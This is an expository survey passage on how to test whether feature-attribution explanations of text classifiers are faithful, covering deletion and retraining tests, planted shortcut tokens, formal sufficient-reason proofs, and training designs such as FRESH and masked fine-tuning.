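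### Deleting words, with and without retraining

A deletion test, such as comprehensiveness, gradually removes the words that an explanation method ranks highest. The faster the model's confidence or accuracy falls compared with random removal, the better the ranking.

The test favours methods that also work by deletion. For example, no other method can beat leave-one-out at choosing the single word whose removal lowers the output most. Part of the drop may also occur because deleting words produces text unlike the model's training data.

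Hooker and colleagues (2019) proposed to repair this with a procedure called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain":

1. Use the explanation method to rank the features of every training and test example.
2. Remove the same share of top-ranked features from all of them.
3. Train a new model on the reduced training examples.
4. Measure its accuracy on the reduced test examples, and compare it with the accuracy after random removal.

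The new model has been trained on incomplete examples, so they are no longer unlike its training data. In experiments on images by Hooker and colleagues, removing a random 90 per cent of the pixels reduced a network's accuracy from about 77 per cent to below 1 per cent, but a network retrained on such images still reached about 64 per cent. Most of the original decline therefore came from the images being unlike the training data, not from lost information. With retraining, removing the pixels that many popular explanation methods ranked as most important reduced accuracy no more than removing pixels at random.

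Retraining also changes what the test measures. Suppose the original classifier relies on "superb" and ignores "wonderful", and an explanation method correctly ranks "superb" first. When "superb" is removed, the retrained classifier learns to use "wonderful" and is just as accurate, so the test gives a correct explanation a bad score. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021) reduce this problem by removing a few words, retraining, ranking the remaining words again with the new model, and repeating. They tested four methods on eight text datasets and found that faithfulness depended on both the model and the task.

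The gaps left by removed words can also reveal the label. If a method marks "not" as important in negative reviews and nothing similar in positive ones, a model retrained without the marked words can learn that a gap before an adjective means "negative". Its accuracy then stays high even though the important word is gone. Rong and colleagues (2022) found this kind of leak in image tests, where the shape of the removed area revealed the class.

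Retraining also takes a lot of computation. Comparing four methods and random removal at five levels, with five seeds each, takes 125 training runs. This is rarely feasible for a large language model, and the result would describe the 125 new models better than the one people use.

### Planting a shortcut in the training data

A more direct test is to make the model rely on something known and see whether the method finds it. Bastings and colleagues did this for text classifiers:

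1. Invent two tokens, one that will always mean "positive" and one that will always mean "negative".
2. Copy some real training texts, insert one of the tokens at a random place and set the label to match it. These copies made the training data 20 per cent larger.
3. Train one model on the extended data and another on the original data.
4. Test both on new texts with inserted tokens. The model trained on the extended data should almost always be right, and the other should do no better than guessing.
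5. Explain the predictions of the model that learned the shortcut, and count how often the planted token comes first.

Step 4 shows that the model uses the planted token and that nothing else in the texts predicts the label. Accuracy on these texts was at least 99.7 per cent with the shortcut and 50 per cent without it. Learning the shortcut lowered accuracy on ordinary texts by at most 0.6 points on average.

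They also planted two harder shortcuts. In one, a token determines the label only if a second token occurs in the same text. In the other, the order of two tokens determines the label. For both, the score is the share of the top two places taken by the planted tokens. The table gives the results on short film reviews for BERT and for an older recurrent network.

| Method | Recurrent network: single token / token in context / ordered pair | BERT: single token / token in context / ordered pair |
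|---|---|---|
| Length of the gradient | 0.95 / 0.50 / 0.51 | 0.99 / 0.99 / 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.00 / 0.76 / 0.92 | 0.29 / 0.58 / 0.31 |
| Integrated gradients, with a placeholder token as baseline | 1.00 / 0.87 / 0.71 | 0.71 / 0.58 / 0.71 |
| LIME, with 3,000 altered texts | 1.00 / 0.84 / 0.85 | 0.98 / 0.88 / 0.77 |

No method was best in every test. The length of the gradient was almost perfect for BERT, but for the recurrent network it found only about half of the tokens in the two-token shortcuts. Gradient times input did much better on the recurrent network than on BERT. LIME was the most consistent of the four methods.

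Details that users rarely see made as much difference as the choice of method. For BERT and a single planted token, scoring each word by the length of its gradient gave 0.99, while averaging the gradient's components gave at most 0.43. Integrated gradients with a zero-vector baseline matched gradient times input in all nine BERT tests, with scores between 0.29 and 0.59. Someone who saw the two methods agree might have trusted them, although they usually missed at least some of the planted tokens.

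A method that finds easy shortcuts may still miss harder ones. With the recurrent network on long film reviews, gradient times input found every single-token shortcut but scored only 0.35 when the shortcut depended on a second token. The results come from one training run per model, and the shortcuts all consist of particular words. A model could also rely on a review's length or sentence structure, which word scores can't show.

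### Taking the answer from a select-then-predict model

Because planted tokens are artificial, Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2019), in *Can I Trust the Explainer?*, looked for cases with known answers in a model trained normally on real beer reviews. The model used Lei and colleagues' select-then-predict design, in which the predictor receives only the selected words. An explanation that ranks an unselected word above a decisive selected one should therefore be wrong.

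The selector can pass on hidden information about words it did not select, so the test could use only reviews where this didn't happen. To find them, the whole model was run again on the selected words alone, and a review was kept only if the model selected exactly the same words again. Suppose a model reduces "not good" to "not" and predicts a rating of 0.1. If it receives only "not", it selects nothing and predicts 0.5. The word "good" must have affected the first prediction although the model did not select it, so the review is discarded.

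This check removed 16 per cent of the reviews for appearance, 39 per cent for palate and 72 per cent for aroma. A further filter kept only reviews with at least one decisive word, meaning a selected word whose removal changes the predicted rating by at least 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. This left between 7,621 and 20,508 reviews, depending on the aspect.

The test covered LIME, SHAP (in a version that works on any model), and L2X, which trains a separate network to pick a fixed number of important words. In each cell below, the first number is the share of reviews where the method ranked an unselected word first. The second is the share where it ranked any unselected word above a decisive one.

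| Method | Appearance | Aroma | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 4.2% / 24.4% | 14.8% / 32.1% | 2.9% / 13.9% |
| SHAP | 4.7% / 16.8% | 4.2% / 13.5% | 2.7% / 9.2% |
| L2X | 6.6% / 28.9% | 13.0% / 31.6% | 12.8% / 29.8% |

In one palate review, the model had used only the word "gorgeous". LIME gave that word almost no weight, and both LIME and SHAP ranked "mouthfeel" and "lacing" highest. "Mouthfeel" is relevant to how a beer feels in the mouth, so a person checking the explanation for plausibility might well have approved it.

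Some of these errors may be correct explanations under a different definition of a word's importance. Camburu and colleagues describe a program that returns 0.9 if a review contains "very good", otherwise 0.7 if it contains "nice", otherwise 0.6 if it contains "good". For "The movie was nice, in fact, it was very good", the program finds "very good" and returns 0.9 without checking for "nice". Yet the Shapley values are 0.42 for "good", 0.37 for "nice" and 0.12 for "very". "Nice" gets a positive value because it would have raised the score if "very" or "good" had been missing. A test based on selected words counts this as an error, although the calculation is correct.

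SHAP nevertheless made the fewest errors in almost every comparison, and L2X did poorly even though it is designed to select words. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* suggests that L2X did poorly because the user has to fix the number of words in advance.

The check for hidden information isn't complete either. It shows that removing all the unselected words together leaves the prediction unchanged, but the effects of two of those words could cancel out. It could also miss the full-stop code described earlier. If the selector receives only a full stop and keeps it, the review passes the check, even though words like "funny" originally made the selector choose it.

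In *A Framework for Evaluating Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers*, Carmichael and Scheirer (2021) avoid hidden signals by using models whose output is a sum of separate parts, so each part's contribution is known. They found that an explanation can be accurate overall and still be wrong about how important individual features are.

### Questions that attributions cannot answer

Tests can show that a method fails in particular cases. A theorem by Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, shows that for some questions no amount of careful reading of the scores can help. It applies to every method with two properties:

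- **Completeness:** the scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its average output for the baseline.
- **Linearity:** if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's score depends only on its own function.

SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties, and their developers presented such properties as advantages.

A small example shows the problem. Let b be the strength of "good", with a baseline of 0 and an actual value of 1. Both of these models give 0.5 at the baseline and 0.9 at the actual value:

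- Model A rises steadily, so f = 0.5 + 0.4b.
- Model B rises to 1.0 at b = 0.8 and then falls back to 0.9 at b = 1.

With only one feature, completeness fixes the score at 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 for both models, so a user can't tell from the score whether a slightly stronger word would raise the output. It would for model A, but not for model B if B's output continues to fall beyond 1.

The theorem makes this general. A user looks only at the attribution and decides whether the model has a certain behaviour near the input, such as rising or falling. Sensitivity is the probability of detecting the behaviour when it is there, and specificity is the probability of correctly ruling it out when it isn't. Both refer to the worst case among the models in question. Then:

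specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, so it already reaches this limit. The proof assumes that the feature can vary continuously around its value and that the baseline includes values outside the range the user cares about. It also assumes that the possible models are flexible enough to combine any behaviour near the input with straight-line behaviour elsewhere, as neural networks of moderate size usually are.

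Bilodeau and colleagues identify three ways to avoid this problem. When changes to the input are small enough, the gradient gives the correct answer because it measures the slope at the input, which is 0.4 for model A and −0.5 for model B. The problem also doesn't arise for linear models, because they behave the same way everywhere. The third way is to skip the attribution and run the model on many altered inputs. In one of their examples, about 20,000 runs detect whether a model is sensitive to any of ten features with over 90 per cent probability and no false alarms, provided that the output can't change too abruptly.

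The theorem concerns the worst case, so it doesn't prove that SHAP is useless for the networks people actually train. The same paper reports experiments on such networks, with ten trained on each of five datasets of tables and three of images. SHAP and integrated gradients came close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better than guessing on tables, but no method did on images.

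None of these experiments used text. The proof also assumes continuous inputs, while a word is either present or absent. A user who wants to know what happens without a particular word can delete it and run the model again. The theorem is more relevant to claims about small changes in a word's vector. It doesn't affect the use of Shapley values to divide a change in the output among the words.

### Proving that some words are enough

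A formal proof can cover every altered text within a stated range, while running the model covers only the texts that someone tried. A set of words S is a sufficient reason for a prediction if the model gives the same label to every text that keeps the words in S, whatever replaces the other words within that range. The sufficiency score, by contrast, compares the model's confidence on only two texts.

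The earlier formula for the toy black box's probability of "positive", where a and b are the strengths of "not" and "good", shows what such a proof involves:

f(a, b) = 0.5 − 0.1a + 0.4b − 0.7ab

To check whether "not" is a sufficient reason for calling "not good" negative, we hold a at 1 and let b vary from 0 to 1. The formula becomes 0.4 − 0.3b, which is never above 0.4, so the verdict is negative for all of the infinitely many values of b. "Good" is not a sufficient reason, because with b at 1 the formula becomes 0.9 − 0.8a, which rises to 0.9 when "not" is removed (a = 0).

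The result depends on the range. If b can go down to −1, which could stand for "bad", then f(1, −1) = 0.7, so "not bad" is positive and "not" alone no longer determines the verdict. If both strengths can only vary between 0.8 and 1.2, the probability never exceeds 0.3, so the empty set is a correct but uninformative sufficient reason.

La Malfa and colleagues (2021) applied this idea to neural text classifiers in *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models*. To check a set S, they proceed as follows:

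1. Keep the vectors of the words in S fixed. Give every other word a box, which is a range of values for each dimension of its vector. The box can be just large enough to contain the vectors of the most similar words.
2. Translate the network into equations. A typical neuron outputs max(0, s), where s is a weighted sum, so it follows one simple rule if s is positive and another if it is not.
3. Have a solver search the boxes for values that lead to a different label.
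4. If the solver finds some, S is not sufficient. If it rules out every possibility, it has proved that S is.

Checking every possible set S would take too long, so La Malfa and colleagues use the solver's counterexamples to narrow the search. Suppose the solver changes the label by altering only "superb" and "wonderful". Every sufficient reason must then contain at least one of these words, because otherwise the same alteration would still change the label. The program collects such conditions, picks the smallest set that meets all of them and sends it to the solver. If the solver finds a new counterexample, the program adds a condition and tries again. The first set that passes is guaranteed to be as small as possible.

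A user can also check for bias with this method by excluding certain words, such as a person's name, from the explanation and searching for a sufficient reason among the rest. If there is none, changing the excluded words within the allowed range can alter the output.

A certificate has several limits. The boxes contain many vectors that don't belong to any word, so the solver may reject a good explanation because of an input that nobody could type. The certificate doesn't cover replacements outside the boxes, or inserted or deleted words, since the method keeps the length of the text fixed. A prediction can also have several sufficient reasons. In an example from *Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, either "good" or "refreshing" is enough for a favourable verdict on a beer's taste, so a program that returns only one omits the other. Finally, a proof that some words fix the label doesn't explain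 how the network gets from those words to the label.

The main obstacle is the amount of computation required. Each neuron described in step 2 can follow one of two rules, so 20 neurons have about a million combinations and 300 have about 10^90. Solvers can rule out many combinations at once, but in the worst case the computation still grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Barceló and colleagues (2020) proved that finding the smallest sufficient reason for a neural network belongs to a class of problems considered even harder than NP-complete ones. La Malfa and colleagues used small networks and texts of up to 100 words. Transformers are harder to translate into equations because attention multiplies quantities that all depend on the input.

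In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan and colleagues (2025) reduce the computation these proofs need by merging neurons to get a much smaller network. They build it so that any sufficient reason for the small network is also one for the original. If the solver can't certify a set of features as sufficient on the small network, they enlarge the network step by step and try again. This made proofs considerably faster, but they tested it on image classifiers far smaller than a language model with billions of parameters.

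### Useful to whom, and for what

A proved explanation may still be of no use to its reader. *Explainable AI for Text Classification* (Cesarini and colleagues, 2024) combined automatic measures with user studies. Explanations made of word scores matched the classifiers' behaviour better than those made of rules. Users found global explanations more satisfying and trustworthy than local ones, but less practical, so asking users which kind they trusted would have favoured the one they found less practical.

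Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should define what explanations are for before they invent more methods. They call the existing methods "ad hoc" in the everyday sense of improvised. They used a language model to help analyse 617 explainability papers from three leading conferences in 2023 and 2024. Of these papers, 77 per cent presented new methods, 11 per cent formally defined the goal and 11 per cent included user studies. More than half claimed to test faithfulness, but the tests measure different things, so a method can pass one and fail another.

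In a survey of 34 researchers and practitioners, 44 per cent didn't know how to check the quality of an explanation, and 24 per cent had either not tested faithfulness or assumed it. More than half had chosen a method because it was easy to use or well documented, while 29 per cent had considered whether rigorous research supported it. Even so, about three quarters said the explanations had helped them moderately or significantly. People who found explanations useful may have been more willing to answer, and these answers can't show whether the explanations were correct.

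*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) is more favourable to existing methods. It argues that science often advances through simplified models, and that imperfect explanations can also advance it if researchers validate them. In biomedical research, for example, such explanations have suggested new hypotheses. This defence is sound when an experiment can later test the hypothesis, but it doesn't help someone who has to decide today whether a classifier rejected an application for a legitimate reason.

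Another objection is that deep learning succeeded long before anyone had a theory of it. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that deep learning had a clear measure of progress, because anyone could see predictions improve, but explanation research has no such measure. They recommend stating for each method who will use the explanation and which result would prove it wrong. Counterfactual explanations are one of their examples of a well-defined goal, since anyone with access to the model can check whether the proposed edit changes the prediction.

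## Whether the three kinds can be combined

A priori explanations come with guarantees but usually cover only part of a modern model, while post hoc explanations work on any model but guarantee very little. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* calls the positions behind them "seemingly incompatible". Supporters of what it calls the intrinsic paradigm believe that people can explain only models designed for explanation, and that such models can perform as well as black boxes. Supporters of post hoc methods believe that people can also explain black boxes, though this may be very hard, and that black boxes will be useful for more tasks.

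The paper finds that intrinsic and post hoc methods both have poor records. Its intrinsic examples include neural module networks, which answer a question by assembling a short readable program, such as "find the numbers, filter them, take the largest". Each step is a separate neural network, and there is little guarantee that the "filter" step actually filters. Researchers also keep proposing post hoc methods and then debunking them. Even if a new method were faithful, nobody could be sure of it without a guarantee.

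The paper describes three designs between these positions. Developers can train a model so that a particular explanation method is faithful to it, so that anyone can measure an explanation's faithfulness with little computation, or so that the model explains itself. Each design depends on an assumption that may be false. Self-explaining models, for example, work only if a model can learn to describe its own reasoning accurately.

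Developers can combine two kinds of explanation by using each for a different part of the system, or by using one to produce the other. They can also train a model so that a later explanation or test becomes valid. The finished system may keep only some of the original guarantees.

### Readable decisions from unreadable features

Zangari (2025), in *Explainable Classification and the Limits of Language Understanding in Language Models*, stacks a simpler classifier on top of black boxes:

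1. Existing tools turn each text into 383 named features. Some are language models that detect irony, offensiveness, 28 emotions or 19 topics. Others count words from ready-made lists or measure readability.
2. A selection procedure drops the least useful features. This leaves 94 for a dataset of sexist and non-sexist posts and 350 for film reviews.
3. XGBoost, a program that adds up the outputs of many decision trees, predicts the label from these features.

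Zangari argues that every system has to take some of its inputs as given, just as a program that reads a sensor has to rely on the hardware. If tests show that an irony detector is reliable, its output can serve as evidence in a larger decision. A developer who also needs to explain the detector can replace it with another layered system.

The table compares several final classifiers with a RoBERTa model that reads the text directly:

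| Classifier | Sexist posts: accuracy | Sexist posts: F1 | Film reviews: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on the features | 88.1% | 64.6 | 87.3% |
| One decision tree on the features | 88.2% | 71.0 | 85.4% |
| XGBoost on the features | 90.7% | 77.0 | 88.9% |
| RoBERTa on the text | 94.6% | 79.6 | 93.5% |

The design resembles a concept bottleneck, but the feature detectors come from other projects and don't change during training, so errors in the verdict can't push hidden information into the "irony" score. The detectors can still be wrong about a particular text. In one of Zangari's examples, the system correctly labels as sexist a post that describes acting on emotions as female behaviour. Its five main reasons include that the post is likely to be about fashion and style and moderately likely to be about student life, though the post mentions neither.

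The final step is also hard to read, because XGBoost combines too many trees for a person to follow. Zangari therefore uses SHAP to explain its predictions, which brings a post hoc method back into the layer that was supposed to be transparent. Logistic regression wouldn't need SHAP, because its weights fully explain how it uses the features. On film reviews it is only 1.6 points less accurate than XGBoost, which seems a reasonable loss in exchange for a complete explanation, although 350 weights make a long list. On the sexist posts, using logistic regression would lower F1 by 12 points.

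Zangari reports that the explanations of XGBoost are more faithful than SHAP explanations of RoBERTa. On film reviews, comprehensiveness was 0.73 for XGBoost and 0.27 for RoBERTa, while RoBERTa did slightly better on sufficiency. These scores are hard to compare because Zangari removed features from XGBoost by setting them to their median values, but removed words from RoBERTa by replacing them with the token for unknown symbols.

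In a small study, 21 volunteers rated explanations from 1 to 7. Their average satisfaction was 4.0 with the named features and 3.6 with lists of important words, a small difference given how widely the ratings varied. Trust in the model's decisions fell after volunteers saw the explanations, from 5.8 to 4.5 with the features and from 5.4 to 3.8 with the words. Lower trust may be appropriate when an explanation mentions an apparently irrelevant topic, such as fashion.

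In *Crossing the Divide*, Zangari, Marcuzzo and colleagues write that developers can control bias by adding or removing feature detectors. However, removing the detector for a sensitive topic doesn't guarantee that the classifier ignores the topic, since other features may carry the same information.

A post hoc method can also be stacked on a readable model. In the weight table for film reviews, three positive words contributed 3 × 2.5 = 7.5 points. For a sum like this, the Shapley value of a feature is its weight times the difference between its value and its average value. If the average review has two positive words, the Shapley value is 2.5 × (3 − 2) = 2.5. This adds a comparison with a typical review, and the original guarantee still holds because anyone can check the result against the table.

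### Extracts chosen by a post hoc method

Select-then-predict models are hard to train because the selector and predictor have to learn together. *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* avoids this with a design called FRESH, in which post hoc scores determine the extract:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on complete texts. This model serves only to score words.
2. Calculate an attribution for each word from this scoring model, for example from its attention weights or gradients.
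3. Keep either the highest-scoring words or the continuous passage with the highest total score. The developer fixes the length in advance.
4. Train a second classifier, the predictor, on these extracts alone.

A new text goes through the scoring model first, and the predictor receives only the extract. For the whole system, the extract is therefore an ad hoc explanation, even though it was chosen with a post hoc method.

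The table gives average F1 scores over repeated runs, with the better of the two ways of forming an extract in each case:

| Task | Share of text kept | Full text | Lei and colleagues' design | FRESH with gradients | FRESH with attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of single sentences | 20% | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| News topics | 20% | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| Results of medical trials | 10% | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
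| Long film reviews | 30% | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Questions about a passage | 20% | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.63 |

FRESH's scores also varied less across random seeds. On single sentences, the F1 score of Lei and colleagues' design ranged from 0.47 to 0.84, while FRESH with attention stayed between 0.80 and 0.82.

As the table shows, performance depends on the attribution method. *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification* (2023) reached the same conclusion with other methods. Its best result on Yelp reviews came from DeepLift, which compares a network's activity on a text with its activity on a neutral reference. The predictor's F1 score was 97.1 with DeepLift's extracts, versus 96.9 for a model that read the full reviews.

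An invented example shows which guarantee survives. Suppose a review says "superb acting, dull plot" and FRESH may keep only one word. The scoring model considers the review positive, and the attribution method ranks "superb" first. The predictor receives "superb" and answers "positive". A reader might draw two conclusions:

- **The predictor used only "superb".** The design guarantees this, because the predictor received nothing else.
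- **"Superb" was the most important word in the review.** This is a post hoc claim about the scoring model, and nothing guarantees it. Another attribution method might have ranked "dull" first, and the predictor would then have answered "negative".

In this example the attribution method determines the verdict, but the explanation doesn't show that. The paper acknowledges this limit. The guarantee holds even if the scores are unfaithful to the scoring model, and the design doesn't show why a particular extract was selected or how the predictor uses it.

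FRESH removes one cause of meaningless extracts. Its scoring model finishes training before the predictor starts, so its training does not reward a code such as a full stop for "positive". But some attribution methods select words that support the scoring model's predicted label. The extract can then convey that label to the predictor, which may largely repeat a decision the scoring model made from the full text.

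FRESH also doesn't explain the developer's original classifier. A company that needs to justify a decision its existing model made last year would get a new model, which might have decided differently.

The researchers also replaced the predictor with three people, who classified each of 100 film reviews from the extracts alone. Their majority verdict was right for 92 per cent of the reviews when the extract was a continuous passage, but also for 84 per cent when a passage of the same length was chosen at random. Being able to guess the label from an extract is therefore weak evidence that the extract contains the most important words.

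### A readable model that guides a black box

In pre hoc and co hoc training, a readable model influences what a black box learns. Acun and Nasraoui (2025), in *Pre-hoc and Co-hoc Explainability*, call the black box f and the readable model g. In pre hoc training, they train g first and leave it unchanged while they train f to minimise:

loss = error of f + λ1 × D(f, g) + λ2 × Σ θ²

D(f, g) measures how much the two models' probabilities differ, and the last term keeps the black box's weights θ small. In co hoc training, both models learn at the same time:

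loss = error of f + error of g + λ1 × D(f, g) + λ2 × Σ θ² + λ3 × Σ φ²

Here φ stands for the weights of g. Acun and Nasraoui define D as the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each model's probabilities with the average of the two. It is 0 when the models agree completely and can't exceed ln 2, or about 0.69. The losses they write out in full contain a related measure that doesn't use the average and has no upper limit.

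The tests used credit applications and film ratings, not text. The readable model was a sparse logistic regression, and the black box was a factorisation machine, which also takes pairs of features into account. In each cell below, the first number is the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The second, called fidelity, uses the same measure to show how well the black box reproduces the readable model's predictions.

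| Model | 100,000 film ratings | 1 million film ratings | Credit applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable model alone | 0.766 | 0.788 | 0.762 |
| Ordinary black box | 0.778 / 0.829 | 0.808 / 0.888 | 0.770 / 0.773 |
| Pre hoc black box | 0.780 / 0.909 | 0.803 / 0.940 | 0.770 / 0.845 |
| Co hoc black box | 0.782 / 0.919 | 0.804 / 0.948 | 0.774 / 0.857 |

Acun and Nasraoui's *In-Training Explainability Frameworks*, an earlier paper with the same results, reports λ1 values of 0.75, 0.5 and 1 for the three datasets. At these settings, fidelity rose considerably while accuracy hardly changed.

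The readable model's weights still explain its own predictions completely, but they don't necessarily explain those of the black box, which has only learned to give similar answers. Two models can give the same answer for different reasons. For example, the readable model might rely on the word "superb" and the black box on "wonderful".

To explain a single prediction, Acun and Nasraoui adjust a copy of g to match the black box on the most similar training examples. The adjusted copy is a post hoc surrogate like LIME's, but it is fitted to real examples instead of randomly altered ones. On the credit data, it gave the same label as the black box for 83 per cent of applications, compared with 61 per cent for LIME. For the other 17 per cent, the applicant would receive reasons for the opposite decision. Each explanation took about 0.01 seconds, compared with 0.38 for LIME.

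Text could make the conflict between accuracy and fidelity worse. A word-count classifier fitted to the toy black box gives "not good" a 0.86 probability of being positive, when the correct value is 0.1. Suppose a developer uses this classifier as g, sets λ1 to 1 and allows f to take any value for "not good". With the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the loss is lowest when f is about 0.22. The black box's probability is then less accurate, and the two models still give opposite labels.

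A black box can be more accurate than g only where the two disagree, and those are the cases that g explains badly. In the experiments, the black boxes scored less than 0.02 above the readable model on every dataset. Because this advantage is so small, a bank could use the readable model and give applicants a complete explanation, as Rudin recommends. Co hoc training may also help, since Acun and Nasraoui report that it improved the readable model's accuracy by up to 3 per cent.

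### Explanations trained on measurements

Post hoc measurements can also help a language model learn to explain itself. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* points out that models usually learn to write explanations from examples written by people, who have no insight into how the model works. Li and colleagues (2025) instead use measured facts about a model's internals as the training targets for its explanations.

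The toy black box shows the idea with a simpler measurement, the effect of deleting a word. For "not good", a developer could turn the results into sentences such as "Without 'not', the label would be positive" and train the model to write them. After enough examples, the model would have to write such sentences for new texts that no one had measured.

The measurement is accurate for the training examples, but the sentences the model generates for new texts may not be. The model might learn that "not" usually matters in English and output this explanation even when its prediction depended on another word. Even a perfectly trained model would have the same limits as the measurement, including any errors from off-distribution inputs.

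These explanations are still easier to test than ordinary ones, because each sentence predicts the result of a specific measurement. A stronger test would use two models that differ only in their random seed, so they may rely on different words. A model that has learned to report on itself should predict its own measurements better than the other model's.

### Making deletion tests valid

Developers can also prepare a model for tests that come later. Deletion scores are unreliable when the model has never learned what to do with missing words. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, solve this during fine-tuning, the stage in which a general language model learns a particular task:

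1. Leave half of the texts in each training batch intact, so that the model still learns to handle complete texts.
2. For each of the other texts, pick a random share between 0 and 100 per cent and replace that share of the tokens with the mask token.
3. After training, mask the tokens that an attribution method ranks highest, for example the top 10 per cent. Calculate the attributions again for the masked text, mask the next 10 per cent, and continue until nothing is left.
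4. Compare the model's performance at each stage with its performance after random masking. The explanation counts as faithful if performance is lower than with random masking.

RoBERTa and similar models were originally trained with the mask token, but usually on texts with only 12 or 15 per cent of the tokens masked. Hase and colleagues' earlier remedy was to mask a fixed number of tokens. Varying the share of masked tokens prepares the model for every stage of the test.

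Madsen and colleagues also check whether the masked texts are unusual inputs for the model. They record the model's internal values on randomly masked texts and calculate how likely the values for the test texts would be if they came from the same distribution. A very low probability shows that there is a problem, but a high probability doesn't rule one out.

Without masking during training, the toy black box's probability of 0.4 for "not" alone might be an accident of the random seed. A model trained with masking would have processed many texts in which "not" was visible and the next word was hidden. Its output for such a text would estimate how often those texts are positive, so the sufficiency score of "not" would reflect something the model learned from data.

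They tested nine attribution methods on 16 datasets. Methods that themselves mask words, such as leave-one-out, became consistently more faithful and generally did better than gradient-based methods, some of which also improved. Unlike ROAR, the test needs no retraining, so the scores apply to the model people actually use.

Unlike IvRA's training for comprehensiveness, random masking doesn't favour any particular explanation, so the test can still distinguish good attributions from bad ones.

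Because the test takes little compute, a program can search for the order of masking words that lowers performance fastest and present that order as the explanation. Madsen and colleagues therefore call their model indirectly explainable. A successful search shows only which words' absence hurts the prediction most, not how the model combines them.

A method by Bhalla and colleagues (2023) adapts the model to one kind of explanation. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* describes how an algorithm removes unnecessary features from the input and the model learns to make predictions from those that remain. Using an algorithm avoids a second trained network, which could learn to encode the answer in its selection. As in FRESH, the removed features can't contribute directly to the prediction if the model receives only the remaining ones. But this doesn't guarantee that the removed features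 were unnecessary, and the model may behave differently on off-distribution inputs.

### Training for short sufficient reasons

Finding the smallest sufficient reason, the fewest words that determine the label, is very hard after training. *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025) proves that this is true even if the other words can only be replaced with a fixed token. Unless NP-hard problems have efficient solutions, no efficient approximation method can guarantee a result much better than the whole text in the worst case.

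Their alternative is to train the model to supply sufficient reasons itself:

1. The network reads the full text and produces a label, together with a score between 0 and 1 for every word.
2. The words whose scores reach a threshold form the proposed reason.
3. The program replaces all the other words and runs the network again.
4. Training adjusts the network to minimise a loss with three parts:

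loss = prediction error + λ × disagreement between the two runs + ξ × sum of the word scores

The second part pushes the network to give the altered text the same label as the original, and the third keeps the reason short, because otherwise the network could always select the whole text.

The replacement in step 3 determines what kind of sufficiency the network learns. The program can insert mask tokens, draw random replacements from a chosen distribution, or search within a small range for the replacement most likely to change the label. Bassan and colleagues tested the method on images and text and report that it produced short, faithful reasons much more efficiently than post hoc methods, with similar predictive performance.

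Suppose the network selects "not" as the reason for classifying "not good" as negative. In the toy black box, "not" alone gives "negative" a probability of 0.6, so the disagreement part of the loss is −ln 0.6 = 0.51. Adding "good" to the reason lowers this to −ln 0.9 = 0.11 but makes the reason longer. The network can also reduce the loss by becoming more confident that "not" alone is negative. Training can therefore make words sufficient that would not have been sufficient in an ordinary model.

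The reason is then correct for the new model, but it may not be meaningful. The same network selects the words and classifies the altered text, so it could learn to let a full stop stand for "positive". The label also comes from the first run, on the full text, so changing the word scores would not change it. The method therefore lacks FRESH's guarantee that the predictor's label depends only on the selected words.

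Users can check a proposed reason instead of relying on the training, because checking one reason is much easier than finding the smallest. If the claim is that the label stays the same when mask tokens replace the other words, a single run is enough to check it. If the replacements are random, 300 runs without a changed label give 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 1 per cent of such replacements would change it. A claim about every possible replacement within a range still needs a proof from a solver.
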